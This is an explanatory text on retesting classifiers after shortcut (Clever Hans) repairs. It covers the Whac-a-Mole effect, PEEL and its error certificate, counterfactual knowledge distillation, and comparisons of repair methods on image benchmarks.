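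## Testing again after a repair

Once testers have confirmed a shortcut, developers can try to remove it, usually by retraining the model on examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Testers then need new cases to check the result, because the model has now trained on the old ones. The repair can also change how the model handles other cues.

### Why the old test cases no longer count

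A model can memorise its training examples. Delzer and Bender trained a network to tell dark squares from bright ones, using 800 images. In 98% of them, the brightness of the background also indicated the correct label. The network correctly classified all 16 training images in which the background conflicted with the label, but on new images its accuracy was only 1.8% in the worst group (a group is all images with the same label and the same type of background).

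The network already classified those 16 images correctly, so anyone who tested it on them would have concluded that it had no shortcut. Retraining on them barely helped for the same reason. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a common repair method, retrains only the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. After DFR on these images, the network's accuracy on new images, averaged over the groups, rose from 51.1% to 52.1%.

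Edited inputs have the same problem. If developers paste tags onto 200 healthy X-rays and retrain on them, correct answers on those 200 images show only that the model has learned them. It might learn to ignore pasted tags, which have unusually sharp edges, and still rely on real ones. Testers should therefore set aside some patients before the repair begins, including real conflicting examples if there are any. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, tested their repaired BERT on HANS, a separate test set.

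### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Removing one shortcut can make a model worse on inputs where a different cue conflicts with the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues described this in 2023 as the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with a simplified linear model that has one proper feature and several cues. In the version based on logistic regression, the strength of each is

strength = log(p / (1 − p))

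where p is the share of training examples in which it points to the correct label. A feature that is right 88% of the time has a strength of about 2. If the proper feature points to the correct label, the margin for a group is

margin = proper feature + aligned cues − conflicting cues

The model classifies the group correctly if the margin is above zero. Cues that retraining has removed no longer affect the margin. The table shows the margins for a proper feature of strength 2 and two cues, A (strength 1.5) and B (strength 3).

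| Group | Before the repair | A removed | B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue conflicts | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only A conflicts | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Only B conflicts | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Both conflict | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Before the repair, the model is right when only B conflicts, because A makes the margin positive (2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5). After the repair removes A, the margin is −1 and the model fails. Its weight for B is unchanged, but A no longer offsets it. The worst group's margin still rises from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that removing a cue always raises that margin in this model.

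Removing B alone would have fixed every group. The model gets every group right once the proper feature is stronger than the remaining cues combined, so developers should remove the strongest cue first.

The table also shows how a test that counts changed answers can miss shortcuts. If both cues are aligned, reversing either one lowers the margin but leaves it above zero, so the answer stays the same. In an experiment with eight planted shortcuts, counting changed answers found none of them in three of five runs. Measuring how far the model's output moved found all eight.

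Alavi checked the rule on neural networks that distinguished cats from dogs. The photos had a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each matching the label 95% of the time. An ordinarily trained network scored 99.2% on similar photos and 0% on its worst group. Alavi then retrained networks with every combination of cues removed. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. In groups where a removed cue had matched the label and a remaining cue conflicted with it, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points.

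One prediction failed. Groups with no conflicting cues left should not have changed when another cue was removed, but they lost 8.5 points. Alavi attributes the drop to photos in which the animal was hard to recognise and the aligned cues had supplied the right answer.

The effect was smaller in bird photos with two cues, a background and a watermark. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photos where only the watermark conflicted. Removing the watermark cue lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on photos where only the background conflicted. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after removing the background cue, to 85.8% after removing the watermark cue, and to 98.2% after removing both.

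A new test should therefore cover every combination of the known cues and labels, not just the cue that developers tried to remove. Three yes-or-no cues and two labels make 16 groups. Some will be almost empty in real data, so testers may have to fill them with edited inputs.

### Bad edits in the training data

Validators sometimes accept an edit that has changed the correct label. Suppose an edit meant to erase a hospital tag also erases the signs of disease. The training set then contains a healthy-looking lung labeled "diseased", so the signs of disease predict the label less reliably and the remaining cues become relatively stronger predictors.

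In the linear model based on logistic regression, every group stays correct as long as the share of bad edits is below

(p − q) / (2p − 1)

Here p is how often the proper feature is right, and q is how often a single cue as strong as all the remaining cues combined would be right. In the example, p is 0.881. The limit is 8.3% if only A remains (q = 0.818) and 50% if no cues remain (q = 0.5). Validator errors therefore matter most when the repair is incomplete.

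The tolerance of wrongly accepted edits can disappear if the training data have no noise, meaning that the proper feature and the remaining cues always match the label. In one simulation of this extreme case, a single wrongly accepted edit among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. In that example the proper feature contradicted the label and the remaining cues did not, so a model that fitted every example came to follow the cues. A penalty on large weights restores some tolerance, and one genuine example in which a remaining cue contradicts the label can do the same.

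Neural networks were less fragile, but 5% bad edits still lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background cue was removed from the bird photos. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10% in this case. Accounting for the unequal class sizes reduced the prediction to 3%, which fits better, but Alavi made this adjustment after seeing the results.

### How PEEL works

Alavi's repair procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), follows from this theory:

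1. Propose types of edit, such as replacing the background.
2. Make the edits and keep those that a validator accepts.
3. Measure how far each type moves the model's output, and compare this with the effect of placebo edits.
4. Audit a random sample of the accepted edits, and discard any type that too often changes the correct label.
5. Retrain on edited examples, with a penalty if the model's output differs between an original and its edited version.
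6. Repeat until no type of edit has a significantly larger effect than the placebos.

To test the audit, Alavi added a deliberately bad edit to the options for the bird photos. The edit replaced the bird with a bird of the other class but kept the old label. The audit rejected it, and the repaired network reached 98.2% on its worst group, compared with 85.6% without the audit.

MD-Peel, the version that proposes edits based on the model's mistakes, depends heavily on the quality of those edits. The table lists worst-group accuracy on test images.

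| Benchmark | Ordinary training | MD-Peel, exact edits | MD-Peel, generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with background and watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |

With exact edits, the shortcuts had little remaining effect on new conflicting images. However, these edits vary the images in the same way the benchmarks do. For Waterbirds, they use new photos of the same four kinds of scenery, so the results do not show how the network would handle other scenery.

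The generated edits damaged the bird or car in at most 0.3% of cases, but they often failed to change the cue. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true type of background. Validators therefore need to check both that the cue has changed and that the label has not. On the celebrity photos in CelebA, the generated edits did not help.

Choosing the edits carefully may also be unnecessary. A language model that Alavi trained on all 12 available kinds of rewriting scored 64.7% on HANS, compared with 62.4% with PEEL's selection, 62.8% with MD-Peel's and 59.0% without rewriting.

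### What PEEL's certificate covers

PEEL also produces a certificate, which is an upper limit on the repaired model's error rate:

error ≤ error on ordinary data + f / (1 − b) + allowances for sampling error

f is the share of accepted edits that change the model's prediction, and b is an upper bound on the share of bad edits, estimated from the audit. The calculation uses the type of edit with the largest f / (1 − b). If the model is wrong on 2% of ordinary inputs, f is 4% and b is 5%, the limit before the allowances is 2% + 4% / 0.95, or about 6.2%.

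The limit applies to any mixture of ordinary inputs and valid edits of the tested types. It does not cover other cues, or several types of edit applied to the same input. It also does not limit the error rate on conflicting examples alone. A randomly chosen background matches the label about half the time, so a model's error rate on the conflicting half could be much higher than the limit.

The certificate assumes that the audit makes no mistakes and that the valid edits come from a representative set of inputs. It also requires data and audited edits that were not used to find or repair the shortcuts. On the bird photos, the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%, well below the limit of 7.8% to 8.9%. Alavi's experiments used a second model or the benchmark's own records for all the auditing, so it is unknown how well people would do it.

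### Repair with checked counterfactuals

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), the repair method behind Delzer and Bender's edited photos of smiling faces. CFKD retrains the network on generated images that flip its prediction but, according to a validator called the teacher, keep their original label. Because CFKD makes its own conflicting examples, it can work even if the original data contain none.

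*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compared four teachers on the images of squares. A person, a model trained on unbiased data and a program that knew where the square was all improved the network. A teacher that answered at random reduced its performance to chance. This confirms that the teacher's judgment matters, but squares are much easier to judge than tumours, and this is the only experiment with a human teacher. Most of the others used the model trained on unbiased data.

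CFKD selects the final network by its feedback accuracy, which relies on the teacher's judgments. The same teacher also labelled the new training images, so feedback accuracy is not an independent test. It will not reveal a shortcut that the teacher shares with the network.

### Five repair methods compared

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on new images that included enough conflicting examples to measure each group. Group DRO gives more weight during training to groups with high error. P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's internal activity that represents the cue, then removes it. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

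The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the first eight rows, the cue was linked either to both classes or to only one of them.

| Task and cue | Before | CFKD | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (both) | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% (RR-ClArC) |
| Squares, background brightness (one) | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% (RR-ClArC) |
| Smiling, watermark (both) | 7.3% | 51.2% | 34.1% (DFR) |
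| Smiling, watermark (one) | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% (RR-ClArC) |
| Blond hair, gender (both) | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% (RR-ClArC) |
| Blond hair, gender (one) | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% (RR-ClArC) |
| Tumour, hospital's colours (both) | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% (RR-ClArC) |
| Tumour, hospital's colours (one) | 42.1% | 36.2% | 75.6% (Group DRO) |
| Ovarian follicle stage, size | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% (DFR) |

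CFKD had the highest average accuracy over the groups in six of the nine cases, but its accuracy on the worst group exceeded 80% in only two. In the second tumour test, CFKD left the average unchanged and lowered accuracy on the worst group. Most repairs therefore seem to have reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut without eliminating it, although some tasks may be hard to learn from so few images.

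The other four methods had an advantage because Delzer and Bender gave them the correct group labels, which developers rarely have. When the researchers used spectral relevance analysis to find the groups instead, they got usable labels in only five of the nine cases. With these labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy in the first smiling test fell from 32.6% to 12.6%.

The clustering also picked up unplanned cues, sorting some hair photos by background colour and some tumour images by a black bar across the picture. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these cues, so they could not test whether the repaired networks relied on them. The additive rule suggests that these cues could matter more once the intended cue is gone.

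Choosing the best version of each repaired network was another weak point. In the first eight cases, the validation data contained only two images from each rare group, so accuracy on each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The comparison is also not independent evidence for CFKD. Both researchers helped write the 2025 paper, and the two papers report identical average accuracies for CFKD on all five tasks, so they probably describe the same runs.

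### Adding the cue to every class

Pahde and colleagues' procedure for finding more images with the same cue is part of a longer cycle called Reveal to Revise. Its four steps are to find suspicious behaviour, represent the cue inside the network, repair the network and evaluate it again. In the last step, they add the cue to held-out test images of every class, creating new conflicting examples, and compare accuracy with and without the cue.

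The table shows results for one type of network, ResNet50, with three planted cues. The repair is a version of P-ClArC that acts only on selected images, such as those that seem to contain the cue.

| Images and planted cue | No cue, before | Cue added, before | No cue, after | Cue added, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, black circle | 87% | 28% | 87% | 60% |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 97% | 60% | 97% | 92% |
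| Chest X-ray, extra brightness | 81% | 42% | 81% | 76% |

The remaining gap is 5 points for the timestamp and the brightness, but 27 points for the black circle, so the model clearly still used that shortcut. RR-ClArC worked better on this type of network and nearly closed the gap for all three cues. The researchers planted these cues and then added them again in the same form, so the results do not show whether the repairs also worked for natural cues such as rulers and plasters.

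Testing on images without the cue is also necessary, because a repair can remove useful information along with the shortcut. P-ClArC greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary chest X-rays in another type of network, VGG16.

Explanations can also make a repair look more successful than it was. Pahde and colleagues measured how much of the heatmap fell on the cue and how sensitive the network was to the direction representing it. For VGG16 on skin photos, P-ClArC had the best scores on both measures, but the network's accuracy was still poor when the black circle was added to the test images.
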